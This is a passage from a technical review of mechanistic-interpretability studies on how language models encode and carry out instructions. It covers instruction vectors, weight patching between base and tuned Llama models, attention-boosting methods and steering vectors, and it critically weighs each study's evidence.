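The study's logit results are a better test, and they are mixed. The effect was superadditive in the 1B base model, where copying layers 6 and 14 together raised the logit of the right colour by 1.15, compared with 0.55 for layer 6 alone and at most 0.37 for layer 14 alone. In the 7B DPO model, layers 0 and 1 raised the logit of the right answer about flying by 4.05 and 3.44 separately, but by only 4.41 together. Layers 4 and 8, the pair with the large gain in rank, lowered the answer's logit by at least 0.77 on average, and its rank improved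 because the logits of competing tokens fell further.

Two copies that each lower the answer's logit can also satisfy the study's inequality. On antonyms in the 1B base model, copying layer 3 lowered the logit by 5.42, copying layer 1 lowered it by at least 6.49, and copying both lowered it by 5.60. This counts as superadditive because the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the two losses, but the simplest reading is that both copies did much the same damage.

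Where the effect is real, it may have an ordinary explanation. Heads at later tokens read from the filler token's position at every layer. If researchers copy the vector only at layer 4, the model computes the higher layers at that position without access to the instruction's words, and the result can drift from what the full prompt would have produced. If they copy it only at layer 8, heads in the layers below have already read the uninformative filler. Copying at both layers gives useful input to both groups of heads, so an answer that depends on both will improve much more than one would expect from either copy alone.

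*Patches of Nonlinearity* concludes that causal graphs, the usual way to describe a circuit, are unsuitable because of such interactions. That seems too strong, since a node in a causal graph can compute any function of its inputs, including one that requires two inputs at once. The interactions, such as those between two heads that must work together, are a problem for experiments that patch one component at a time.

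### Tracing paths through the model

To find out how the model uses the summary, *Patches of Nonlinearity* introduces a method that needs no patching. It treats the model as linear in the immediate neighbourhood of one prompt. A neuron that outputs $2x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise, for example, acts like multiplication by 2 at $x = 3$ and like multiplication by 0 at $x = -3$. For any particular prompt, an MLP block then reduces to one matrix:

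$$V = W_2\, D\, W_1$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the block's weights, and the diagonal matrix $D$ records how strongly each neuron responds to that prompt. The same trick works for normalisation. If we also hold the attention weights at their values for the prompt, the final scores become a sum over all the paths that lead from an input token to the output. A path $P$ from token $T_i$ contributes

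$$W_U\, P\, W_E\, T_i$$

where $W_E$ turns the token into a vector and $W_U$ turns the final vector into scores.

The number of paths grows too fast to check them all, so the researchers followed each head only to the token it attended to most, and kept a path if its contribution ranked the right answer among the top 100 tokens. They later repeated the analysis with the two most-attended tokens on 20 prompts and with the three most-attended on 15, instead of the original 100. Memory limits restricted all of this work to the 1B models.

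For most of the main tasks, more of these high-ranking paths started at the last token of the instruction than at any other token examined. The exception was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." Here the most paths started at the first full stop, after "fly". The heads active there also resembled those active at the end of the instruction about colours, unlike the heads active at the final full stop. The study's explanation is that the instruction was already complete at the first full stop, so the model summarised it there, and the second sentence only added a detail about format. This is plausible and would mean that a model can start summarising before the instruction ends. But the evidence comes from one instruction, and on antonyms, more paths started at the token just before the full stop than at the full stop itself once the analysis included more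 than one token per head.

The researchers then asked whether different instructions involve different heads. They recorded which heads appeared in high-ranking paths from the end of the instruction, both for the comparative task and for the antonym task. The table gives the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in either, so 1 means the two sets are identical.

| Version of OLMo-2 1B | Tokens followed per head | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
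|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Base | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Base | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| SFT | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| SFT | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 3 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The early layers use nearly the same heads for both tasks, and the later layers differ more. *Patches of Nonlinearity* infers that a general set of early heads writes the summary, and that the summary then determines which later heads carry out the task. On this view, the instruction vector is a "circuit selector".

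The evidence is stronger for the first half of this account than for the second. The overlap in the early layers is high however many tokens the analysis follows, while the overlap in the later layers depends heavily on that choice. For layers 6 to 9 of the base model, the overlap ranges from 0.50 to 1.00. Following only the most-attended token is risky because a head may give most of its attention to the first token of the prompt and less to the word that matters.

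The filter on paths may also create differences between the tasks, because it keeps the paths that favour the right answer. For "happy", it keeps paths that favour "happier" in one task and "sad" in the other. Some later heads could therefore differ simply because they promote different words, without any selection by the summary. The method also holds attention weights and neuron responses fixed, although a selector would have to change them.

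A direct test would be to take a prompt that asks for a comparative, replace its summary with the one for antonyms, and see whether the later heads switch along with the answer. The study does not report this test, so its "circuit selector" remains a reasonable hypothesis about 1B models on tasks with very short answers. Longer or more complicated instructions may work differently.

### What tuning changes

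If base models also form summaries that a probe can tell apart, something else must explain why tuned models follow instructions better. *Patches of Nonlinearity* proposes that tuning is indispensable for giving the summaries their ability to select circuits.

The patching results don't clearly support that. In the 1B models, copying the summary improved the rank of the right answer about as much in the base version as in the tuned ones, and on flying it helped the base version more (0.17, compared with 0.05 and 0.04). On antonyms, the logits favoured the tuned versions. The best combination of two layers raised the answer's logit by 1.73 in the SFT version and 2.24 in the DPO version, but even the best result in the base version was a drop of 5.42. On the harder tasks, the 1B base model had the larger logit gains. According to the study, a vector with a large norm can raise the logits of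 all tokens, which makes logits from different versions hard to compare.

The path analysis offers better support. In layers 6 to 9, the heads used for the two tasks always overlapped less in the tuned versions than in the base version with the same settings. With two tokens per head, the overlap was 0.93 in the base version and about 0.7 in the tuned versions. We would expect this if tuning made the middle layers more sensitive to the instruction. However, the comparison covers only one pair of tasks, and layers 10 to 15 show no consistent difference.

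Davidson and colleagues took function vectors for instructions from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy rose nearly to the level that the same vectors produced in the tuned versions. The effect was minimal or slightly negative in the Llama-3.2 models. Where the transfer worked, the base model could evidently use a good summary, even though it didn't produce an equally effective one from the instruction on its own.

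The two studies examined different positions in the prompt, so this result conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that tuning mainly adds the use of summaries. A function vector imitates what heads write at the end of the prompt, after they have gathered information about the task. An instruction vector sits at the end of the instruction, and heads must still carry its contents to the answer. Tuning could improve that transfer while leaving the first summary and its final use largely unchanged. Davidson and colleagues also compared successive versions of OLMo-2 7B and found that instruction function vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, while the last stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. A full answer would need both kinds of vector from the same model and evidence of which weights tuning changes.

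### Summaries that form just in time

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to the early summary in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They argue that a model forms a usable representation of a task only at certain tokens, mainly just before it has to answer. They studied base versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, giving the models worked examples instead of instructions, and found similar patterns in Qwen3 models.

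They first repeated the task-vector experiment of Hendel and colleagues with up to 32 examples. The vector at the final colon restored more of the model's performance when the prompt contained more examples, so it accumulated evidence about the task. They then tried the other tokens of the format, such as "Q", "A" and the line break, and searched for the best layer for each. Most of these tokens transferred the task poorly or not at all, but a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from tokens throughout the text.

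Li and colleagues distinguish a passive record of the task, which persists across the prompt, from an active representation that appears when it is needed. A passive record would also produce the 98% probe accuracy that *Patches of Nonlinearity* reports at the end of the instruction, so the case for an early, active summary depends on the patching and path results.

Each account may be right for the kind of prompt it studied. In a list of examples, each new pair can change the model's estimate of the task, whereas an instruction is often complete at its full stop. The studies also set different standards for success. Li and colleagues required the model to produce the exact answer, while *Patches of Nonlinearity* counted any improvement in rank. A vector that moves the right answer from tenth place to fifth would therefore be a failure in the first study and a partial success in the second.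 To compare the accounts properly, researchers would have to apply one standard to instructions and examples in the same models.

Li and colleagues also found limits to what a single vector can hold. For two tasks that involved counting the colours or fruits in a short list, the vector recovered less than half the accuracy the model reached with 32 examples in the prompt. One vector could support an answer of several words, but its influence faded when the answer consisted of independent parts. When a task required keeping track of intermediate results, the model relied on information spread over many tokens.

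Expressing a stated value is probably more like these harder cases than like naming an antonym. Even if the model stores a summary of "You value Stimulation" at the sentence's full stop, attention heads would have to retrieve it repeatedly during a long answer, either from the system prompt or from copies the model makes along the way.

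## Which heads and neurons carry the instruction to the answer

A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same layers, heads and neurons and differ only in their weights, so the weight differences must explain why the tuned model follows instructions better. Activation patching is a poor way to find these differences because a copied activation also reflects what earlier components computed.

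In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy weights instead. They give the base model a prompt with an instruction and replace the weights of one head or neuron with those from the tuned model. The rest of the base model is unchanged and supplies the transplanted component's inputs, so if part of the missing signal returns, the component's own weights must have contributed to it.

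### Scoring a transplant

To measure the missing signal, Sun and colleagues first compute an instruction direction for each layer. They do this as for an ordinary steering vector, taking the mean difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction at a fixed token position. They then steer the base model with each direction and choose the layer where steering restores the most compliance. In the main experiments, this was layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of 40 in Llama-2-13B.

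For a model $M$ and a prompt $x$ with the instruction, $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between the residual stream at that layer and the layer's instruction direction. The gap between the two models is

$$G(x) = F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)$$

The score of a component $c$ is the share of this gap that its transplant restores, averaged over prompts:

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{tuned}},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{G(x)}\right]$$

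Suppose the similarity is 0.20 in the base model and 0.70 in the tuned one. If transplanting a neuron raises it from 0.20 to 0.25, the neuron closes 0.05 of the 0.50 gap, so its score is 10%.

The transplant includes all three sets of weights in a neuron. The "gate" and "up" weights determine how strongly the neuron activates, and the "down" weights are the direction it writes. For a head, the transplant includes only the query weights, which produce the query that is compared with earlier tokens, and the output weights, which determine what the head adds to the residual stream. The key and value weights stay as they were in the base model. They determine how earlier tokens match a query and what the head copies from those tokens. In the newer Llama models, several heads share the same key and value weights, so replacing them would change more than one head.

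Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads but 229,376 neurons. Testing the neurons one by one took about 25 hours on three graphics cards, and in the 13B model it took about 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore also use a first-order approximation:

$$E(c) \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{G(x)}\sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p\, \frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}\right]$$

Here $\Delta\theta_p$ is how much tuning changed weight $p$, and the derivative measures how a tiny change in that weight affects the similarity. The approximation scores all the neurons in the 3B model in about six seconds. It is accurate when the similarity changes in proportion to the weights, which is less likely for large changes.

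The top 20 heads under the exact and approximate scores overlapped by about two-thirds in all three models. For neurons, the overlap was 80% in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model. The main text bases the neuron figures on the top 1,000 neurons, but the appendix mentions the top ten MLP layers, which would be a much coarser comparison. According to the appendix, the researchers ran the exact neuron test only in a limited set of cases, so the neuron rankings behind their main conclusions are mostly approximate.

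### Three proposed stages

Sun and colleagues studied six output constraints from IFEval: using no commas, including a title, dividing the answer into sections, putting it in quotation marks, highlighting sections, and writing in English capitals. Their main example is the last, which they call English Capital. On this task, activation patching between the two models identified mostly heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in the early layers.

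They explain the difference by proposing three stages: early neurons produce a signal that the instruction is present, heads in the middle layers gather this signal and route it into the instruction direction, and late neurons turn it into output.

The best evidence about which heads and neurons carry the instruction comes from removing and transplanting them in groups. On English Capital in Llama-3.2-3B, removing a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced compliance, but transplanting the same heads into the base model restored little of it. We would expect this if the heads pass on a signal that the base model doesn't produce. Removing the early neurons reduced compliance more than removing the heads did, and transplanting them restored much more. In the later layers, transplanted neurons again restored far more than transplanted heads, although removing some of those heads did reduce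 compliance.

No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small group of them made it collapse abruptly. When the researchers removed neurons in the late layers, the damage grew more steadily with the number removed. The directions those late neurons write were also easier to match to recognisable tokens.

Tuning seems to change when neurons activate more than it changes what they write. Sun and colleagues recovered much of the full neuron ranking using either the gate weights or the up weights alone. Ranking by the down weights alone did considerably worse. Transplanting neurons chosen by their gate and up weights together also restored more than transplanting neurons chosen by either set of weights alone.

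The ten most important heads in the tuned model attended more to the instruction than the same heads did in the base model, and more than random heads in the tuned model. Attention alone would be weak evidence, as Xu's experiments with misleading heads showed, but here it is consistent with the ablation results.

To connect the early neurons to the heads, the researchers took the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation patching. For each head, they found the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supplied the input the head needed. They compared these neurons with the ones weight patching had selected directly. An overlap of 1 would mean the two lists were identical.

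| Model | English Capital, best head | English Capital, mean of 20 heads | Six tasks, best head | Six tasks, mean of 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.775 | 0.507 | 0.542 | 0.353 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.422 | 0.572 | 0.342 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.543 | 0.365 |

Random lists of 200 neurons would barely overlap, so even the lower figures are far above chance. But the two lists are not independent, because both methods multiply the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same similarity score. A neuron that scores high in one therefore has a good chance of scoring high in the other. English Capital is also the most favourable of the six tasks in every model. The best overlap for highlighted sections in the 8B model was 0.380.

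### How much of the hierarchy comes from the method

Testing one component at a time gives early components an advantage. A transplanted neuron in an early layer receives almost the same input as it would in the tuned model, because few of the weights before it differ, but a neuron in layer 15 receives input from 14 untuned layers. If its new weights respond to a signal that those layers don't produce, it will score zero, however much tuning improved it.

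Activation patching favours later components instead, so some separation between early weights and middle-layer activations would appear even in a model without distinct stages.

The experiments with groups of components are less vulnerable to this, but they compare heads with neurons unevenly. Sun and colleagues transplanted equal percentages of each, from 1% to 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 5% of the neurons contain four times as many transplanted weights as 5% of the heads, and the heads also keep their old key and value weights. Neurons may have restored more compliance partly because the researchers replaced more of the model. The comparison between weight patching and activation patching is fairer because it uses equally large sets of components. When the researchers transplanted the top 5% chosen by each method, the components chosen by weight patching consistently restored more compliance.

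The border between the second and third stages also depends on a choice the researchers made. They scored components before the chosen layer by how much each restored the instruction direction, and components after it by how close each brought the next-token probabilities to the tuned model's. This procedure finds a late "execution" group in any model, so the group's existence is not a discovery. The experiments do show that neurons in that group matter more than heads, subject to the reservation about size.

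The choice of tasks also limits the findings. Of IFEval's 25 types of constraint, Sun and colleagues kept six because only these gave an instruction direction strong enough for the analysis. That is sensible for developing a method, but it favors constraints the method can detect. For the other 19, the model may use several directions at once, or different ones as the answer progresses. The three stages may therefore occur only for instructions with one strong direction.

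Even among the six constraints, the top-ranked heads and neurons overlapped only a little. When the researchers transplanted the 2,000 most important early neurons for one constraint into the base model and tested all six, the constraint they had chosen the neurons for usually improved most. The others sometimes improved too, so the constraints share some neurons. This suggests that the constraints rely on similarly arranged components rather than one set that handles them all.

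A merging experiment suggests that the scores identify useful weights. Sun and colleagues merged two versions of Llama-2-13B that other researchers had trained, one for instructions and one for code, using the scores to set how much of each head and neuron came from each version. The merged model scored 53.97% on IFEval, compared with 40.30% for a simple average of the two. But the instruction-trained version alone scored only 35.51%, so the merger did more than preserve that version's ability. It isn't clear why the scores seem to help this much.

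### Raising attention to the instruction

If heads carry an instruction to the answer, a model might fail to follow it because its heads put too little weight on the instruction's tokens. Researchers can test this by increasing that weight while the model runs. This requires no training and no instruction direction.

A head computes a score for every earlier token and turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax. Adding a constant $B$ to a token's score multiplies its weight by $e^{B}$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If the instruction originally receives a share $s$ of a head's attention, and its weights are multiplied by $m$, the new share is

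$$s' = \frac{m s}{m s + 1 - s}$$

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods that differ in how they set $m$. PASTA reduces the weight of all tokens outside the instruction, but only in heads that performed well in earlier tests. In the paper's experiments, it reduced those weights to a hundredth, equivalent to $m = 100$. SpotLight works on all heads and has a target for the instruction's share of attention, such as 30%. If the share $s$ is below the target, it uses $m = \text{target}/s$, and otherwise it does nothing. The paper's own method, InstABoost, adds the same constant $B$ in every head and layer, so $m$ is always $e^{B}$.

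The table applies these formulas to three imaginary heads, with PASTA at the setting above, a target of 30% for SpotLight, and $m = 5$ for the constant boost.

| Original share of attention on the instruction | PASTA, if it selects the head | SpotLight | Constant boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 23% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 25% | 36% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% | 77% |

SpotLight falls short of its target in the first two rows because of the rescaling. More importantly, it makes a head that gave the instruction almost no attention direct nearly a quarter of its attention there. If that head normally retrieves details from the question, the change may disrupt much of that retrieval. The constant boost barely changes such a head and most affects heads that already attend to the instruction.

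### A theory of competing rules

To explain why a boost should work, Guardieiro and colleagues use Logicbreaks, a simplified model in which a layer applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, add this fact". Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the text. At each step, attention is divided among the rules whose conditions hold. With $n$ applicable instruction rules and $k$ competing ones, the weights of a single rule of each type are proportional to

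$$\frac{e^{B}}{n e^{B} + k} \quad \text{(instruction)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n e^{B} + k} \quad \text{(competing)}$$

Take one instruction rule and four competing rules. Without a boost, each has a weight of 1/5. With $e^{B} = 5$, the instruction rule has 5/9 and each competing rule has 1/9. A competing rule that tries to cancel the instruction must then be stronger by a factor of

$$\frac{n e^{B} + k}{n + k} = \frac{5 + 4}{1 + 4} = 1.8$$

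The same arithmetic predicts that a large boost can prevent the model from using the user's question at all. The question also supplies "competing" rules, many of which are needed for a good answer. A fact enters the model's state only if its rule has enough weight, and a large boost can leave the question's rules with too little.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a small model that they trained to reason with such rules. As they increased $B$, text designed to disrupt the rules had to be repeated more often to succeed. Accuracy on problems without this text fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at $B = 2.5$, a twelvefold multiplier. This confirms the theory's predictions in a model built to fit its assumptions. A chat model has no explicit list of rules, and an instruction such as "sound sad" is hard to write as a rule. For real models, the theory is best read as explaining why there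 should be a trade-off, not as describing the heads.

### Gains and damage

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the average success rate for four types of task, where 1 is complete success.

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.160 | 0.043 | 0.590 | 0.050 |
| Instruction only | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
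| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 | 0.620 |

The instruction alone accounts for most of the success on personas and emotions. Extra attention to the instruction clearly improves results for emotions and improves them less for personas. These tasks are the closest ones here to stated values, because they also require a certain manner or outlook throughout an answer. So weak attention seems to limit compliance with some instructions of this kind.

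Increasing attention to the instruction did not improve results on question answering or toxicity. Guardieiro and colleagues write that their method never harmed performance compared with the instruction alone, though its score on toxicity was slightly lower, by much less than the margin of error. A model that already attends to "answer truthfully" may still fail because it doesn't know the answer, and more attention to the instruction can't fix that.

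Boosting attention to the instruction too strongly can produce answers that follow the instruction but ignore the question. In one example, a model was told to sound sad and asked "How do you define art?" SpotLight with a target of 20% produced a mournful definition of art, but with a target of 40% the answer only described feeling sad. Another model, acting as a judge, gave the first answer a relevance score of 2 and the second a 0. InstABoost's answer stayed relevant even with a multiplier of 19. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream at high strength made the answer to the same question break down into repetition.

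*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) measured this damage on arithmetic word problems with a required answer format. Without intervention, the model used the right format 79.2% of the time and solved 82.7% of the problems. PASTA raised format accuracy to 99.2%, but the model solved only 48.1% of the problems. With SpotLight, format accuracy was 98.8% and the model solved 38.0% of the problems. Variants of the two methods did less harm, with 62.7% and 78.7% of problems solved.

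Kang and Kim's method, DIRECTER, tries to avoid this by checking each token. It multiplies the key vectors of the instruction's tokens by a factor above 1. Since an attention score is the product of a query and a key, this raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, and so exaggerates whatever preference a head already had. The model computes the next token both with and without this change. If $p$ is the original distribution, $i$ its most probable token, and $j$ the most probable token after the change, DIRECTER accepts the change only if

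$$p_j \geq \beta\, p_i$$

For example, if $\beta = 0.3$ and the most likely token originally had a probability of 60%, the new token needs an original probability of at least 18%. If its probability is lower, DIRECTER halves the number of layers in which it scales the keys, keeping the most influential ones, and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the original distribution.

On the arithmetic problems, DIRECTER scored 99.1% for format and 86.9% for correct answers. It raised the average over all the benchmarks from 70.0% to 76.5% and slowed generation by about 16%. A few worked examples in the prompt did about as well on the arithmetic problems (98.9% and 87.1%) but were much less effective on the other benchmarks.

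DIRECTER's check allows only tokens that were already plausible under the model, yet this is often enough to repair the answer. In those cases, the model was close to following the instruction, and a modest shift in attention made it comply.

The figures for PASTA and SpotLight in both studies come from researchers who were proposing a rival method, so they may understate what either could achieve with careful tuning. None of the methods identifies the heads that carry an instruction. SpotLight and InstABoost change every head at once, including any that attend to the instruction without helping the model follow it. Their results are consistent with middle-layer heads routing the signal, but also with many other accounts in which attention matters.

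### Where tuning writes the ability

Two studies seem to disagree about which weights tuning changes. Sun and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models and found larger average changes in the MLP blocks than in attention, especially in the gate weights. They regard this as consistent with their finding that neurons start the signal. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relative changes in the attention modules, spread fairly evenly across the layers, and attributes most of the improvement in its models to those changes.

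The two comparisons cover different kinds of training. The difference between a base model and its tuned version includes everything its developers taught it after pretraining: the chat format, the tone, when to refuse, and probably a lot of mathematics and code. Ye and colleagues started with six models that had already had this training, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and trained them further on 7,906 instructions with checkable constraints. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour the better ones. The reward was the number of constraints an answer satisfied.

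Both results could therefore be right. The first round of tuning may train neurons to detect that a text contains an instruction, while the later training refines which words the heads attend to. Examples in *MulDimIF* are consistent with this, since phrases such as "5 words" and "capitalized" had more influence on the output after training, and irrelevant words had less. But these are a handful of selected cases, and we can't tell from a change in a word's influence which weights caused it.

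More importantly, neither study's figures measure the effects of the weight changes. A weight can change a lot without affecting compliance, for instance if it only alters the tone of the answers, and a small change can have a large effect if many later components depend on it. Ye and colleagues infer a cause from the size of a change when they attribute their gains primarily to attention modules.

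Sun and colleagues also transplanted weights, which gives them causal evidence, but their method treats the two kinds of module unequally. It leaves out the key and value weights, which make up a quarter of the attention weights in Llama-3.2-3B and half in Llama-2-13B. If tuning teaches a model to mark certain tokens as instructions, some of that marking could easily be in the keys, where a head-level transplant would miss it.

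A better test would use the models from *MulDimIF*. One could copy all the attention weights from the model after reinforcement learning into the original model, measure compliance, and then do the same with only the MLP weights. If each swap produced little of the improvement but both together produced all of it, neither module could be said to hold the ability on its own. Running this test on a leading commercial model would require its weights from before and after tuning, which usually only its developer has.

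### The case of length

*How Instruction-Tuning Imparts Length Control* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2025) tests how tuning changes a model's control of word counts. The study asked the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for sentences of three to nine words, in English and Italian. The tuned model received commands such as "Generate a sentence using exactly 5 words", and the base model received openings to continue, such as "This is a sentence with 5 words:". In English, the base model wrote an average of 34.8 words too many, and the tuned model 0.07 too few. In Italian, the averages were 27.3 too many and 0.08 too few, though the tuned model's results varied more than in English.

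To see which layers contributed, Rocchetti and Ferrara calculated how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs directly raised the score of every token the model wrote. They counted this contribution as positive while the text was within the requested length and as negative once it was too long, and averaged over the $K$ tokens of the answer:

$$\text{CWA}_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{sign}_i \cdot \text{contribution}_c(i)$$

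In the tuned model, attention's contributions were positive from about layer 24 of 32 and grew towards the end, especially in English. The MLP blocks' contributions were near zero in English, but in Italian the last block's was clearly positive. In the base model, the later layers often had strongly negative values. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that tuning specialises the later layers for the task.

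The contrast with the base model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the signs depend on the outcome. Suppose a late layer raises the score of each written token by 10 in both models. The tuned model stops after five words, so every sign is positive and the layer averages 10. If the base model writes 40 words, treated here as one token each, 35 of its 40 signs are negative and the layer averages −7.5. The averages differ only because the base model wrote too much.

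The base model's errors may also come mostly from writing on after the sentence is finished, rather than from miscounting. Nothing in the prompt "This is a sentence with 5 words:" requires the text to end after the sentence, whereas the tuned model has learned to stop once it has answered. Learning to stop could by itself remove most of the extra words, but it wouldn't explain how the tuned model so often gets the exact number.

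The comparison within the tuned model avoids both problems but only partly fits the three-stage account. The results are not evidence against early neurons, because a measure of direct contributions would miss an early neuron that works through later heads. But the late MLP blocks contribute little to length control in English, whereas late neurons produced much of the effect on English Capital. Late neurons could still matter for length control if positive and negative contributions within a block cancel out. Stopping on time may also depend on different components from writing in capitals. Rocchetti and Ferrara did not switch any components on or off, which they name as the next step.

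## Is there one internal signal for compliance?

The output constraints that Sun and colleagues tested rely mostly on different heads and neurons. But different components can write to the same direction in the residual stream, so a model might still have one general signal for compliance, meaning a property of its activations that indicates whether it is following any given request. Developers could read such a signal to catch bad answers early, or strengthen it to prevent them. Without one, they would need a separate detector for every kind of instruction.

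The usual evidence for a general signal comes from two ICLR 2025 papers, one by Heo and colleagues and one by Stolfo and colleagues. Rocchetti and Ferrara's *How LLMs Follow Instructions* cites both as suggesting a dedicated "instruction-following dimension", but only Heo and colleagues looked for such a dimension.

### A direction that predicts success

Heo and colleagues gave chat models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3 families everyday tasks with a simple constraint, such as a warm-up plan that avoids positions involving the knees. They sorted the answers by whether each one met the constraint, then trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations on the prompt whether its answer would comply. They call the direction the probe uses the "instruction-following dimension".

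The probe worked well on new tasks, such as writing a CV, when it had been trained on the kind of constraint involved, but it did not generalize to new kinds of constraint. This is evidence against a general signal for compliance. The model may instead have a separate direction for each kind of constraint.

Heo and colleagues also steered along the direction. This turned more failures into successes than random changes did, without making the answers worse, so the direction affects success as well as correlating with it. However, they found that it was more closely related to how a prompt was worded than to how difficult the task or the constraint was. A low reading may therefore mean that the model handles that wording badly. The reading helps predict how well the model will handle a prompt before it answers, but it need not involve any internal check on compliance.

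### A vector for each instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, asked whether a steering vector could replace an instruction or reinforce it. They paired prompts such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same prompts plus a constraint, such as a request for JSON. For each constraint, they computed an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt and scaled it to length 1, which gives a direction $u$. For format constraints, the strength of the steering depends on the activation $x'$ that it changes:

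$$c = \bar{z} - x'^{\top}u, \qquad \text{where } \bar{z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{+\top}u$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is the activation for the $i$-th of $N$ prompts with the constraint. Adding $c\,u$ sets every activation's value along $u$ to the average for prompts with the constraint. If that average is 5, an activation at 4 is raised by 1 and an activation at −2 is raised by 7. This avoids the overshooting that a fixed strength can cause. Stolfo and colleagues steered at every token position in a single layer, which they chose for each constraint using separate examples.

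The steering experiments covered 12 format constraints and 19 languages on the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B. When the prompt did not mention the constraint, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt did mention it, compliance was between 60% and 90% before steering. Steering then noticeably helped two of the four models, and only Phi-3's gain was statistically significant.

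The starting rate of 10% reflects chance, since an answer may happen to contain no commas. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which compares steering with prompting on the same kind of data, reports chance rates of 6.8% to 11.9%. These rates fall to between 1.6% and 7.1% when the paper excludes five constraints that need an argument, such as the number of sections. Such constraints are also hard to enforce with a single averaged vector, because a vector averaged over requests for three, five and ten bullet points can hardly specify how many to write.

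Stolfo and colleagues controlled length by varying the steering strength, and tried several values. For including or excluding a word, they started from the formula above and adjusted the strength on held-out examples. They could also steer format and length at the same time. Vectors from the tuned Gemma 2 models also worked in the base versions, sometimes better than the base models' own vectors, much like the function vectors that Davidson and colleagues transferred.

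None of this requires a common signal, because each constraint has its own vector. The vectors also seem to encode what was requested. In Phi-3, Stolfo and colleagues found that the JSON vector promoted "json" and an opening bracket with a brace, while the bullet-list vector promoted bullets and asterisks. The Urdu vector promoted "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are associated with Urdu but aren't Urdu words.

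The method could be used to look for a common signal. A researcher could average the vectors for many constraints, leaving one out, and test whether the average improves compliance with the omitted constraint when the prompt states it. An improvement would suggest a general push towards obedience, since the content of the other constraints should not help. Han and colleagues find a direction that many stated values share, but a value is a different kind of instruction from a constraint such as a ban on commas.

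### Several features for one instruction

In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that a vector derived from one wording of an instruction barely works when they rephrase the instruction. They therefore took instructions to translate, summarise or include a keyword, and wrote each in six ways, including as questions and in other languages. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B that respond to an instruction however it is worded.

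The score of a feature $j$ is the share of prompts in which adding the instruction switches it on:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,h_{i,j}^{\text{with}} > 0 \ \text{ and } \ h_{i,j}^{\text{without}} = 0\,\right]$$

They used 800 prompts. If a feature is active in 600 of them with the instruction, and was already active in 100 of those without it, its score is 500/800, or 0.625. He and colleagues kept the 15 features with the highest scores and added all of them to the residual stream at once:

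$$z^{\text{new}} = z + \sum_{i=1}^{15} \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of a feature and $\alpha_i$ is its average activation when it is active.

For "Translate the sentence to French", the top features in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B clearly concern translation, French and languages in general, and the 13th promotes French words. The 14th promotes "here" and "Below", and the 15th promotes programming terms. He et al. consider both irrelevant. The 14th may be relevant, since a chat model can easily start its answer with "Here is the translation". It is harder to see how the 15th is relevant, yet it is among the features they add by default. A score based only on activation also selects features that happen to activate with the instruction but don't help the model follow it.

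The steering usually produced partial compliance. When the instruction came after the text it applied to, the GPT-4o-mini grader rated 23% of answers as fully compliant and 64% as meeting a looser standard. When the instruction came first, the figures were 14% and 47%. The features may be easier to find when the instruction comes last, because the method reads them at the last token of the prompt, which is then part of the instruction.

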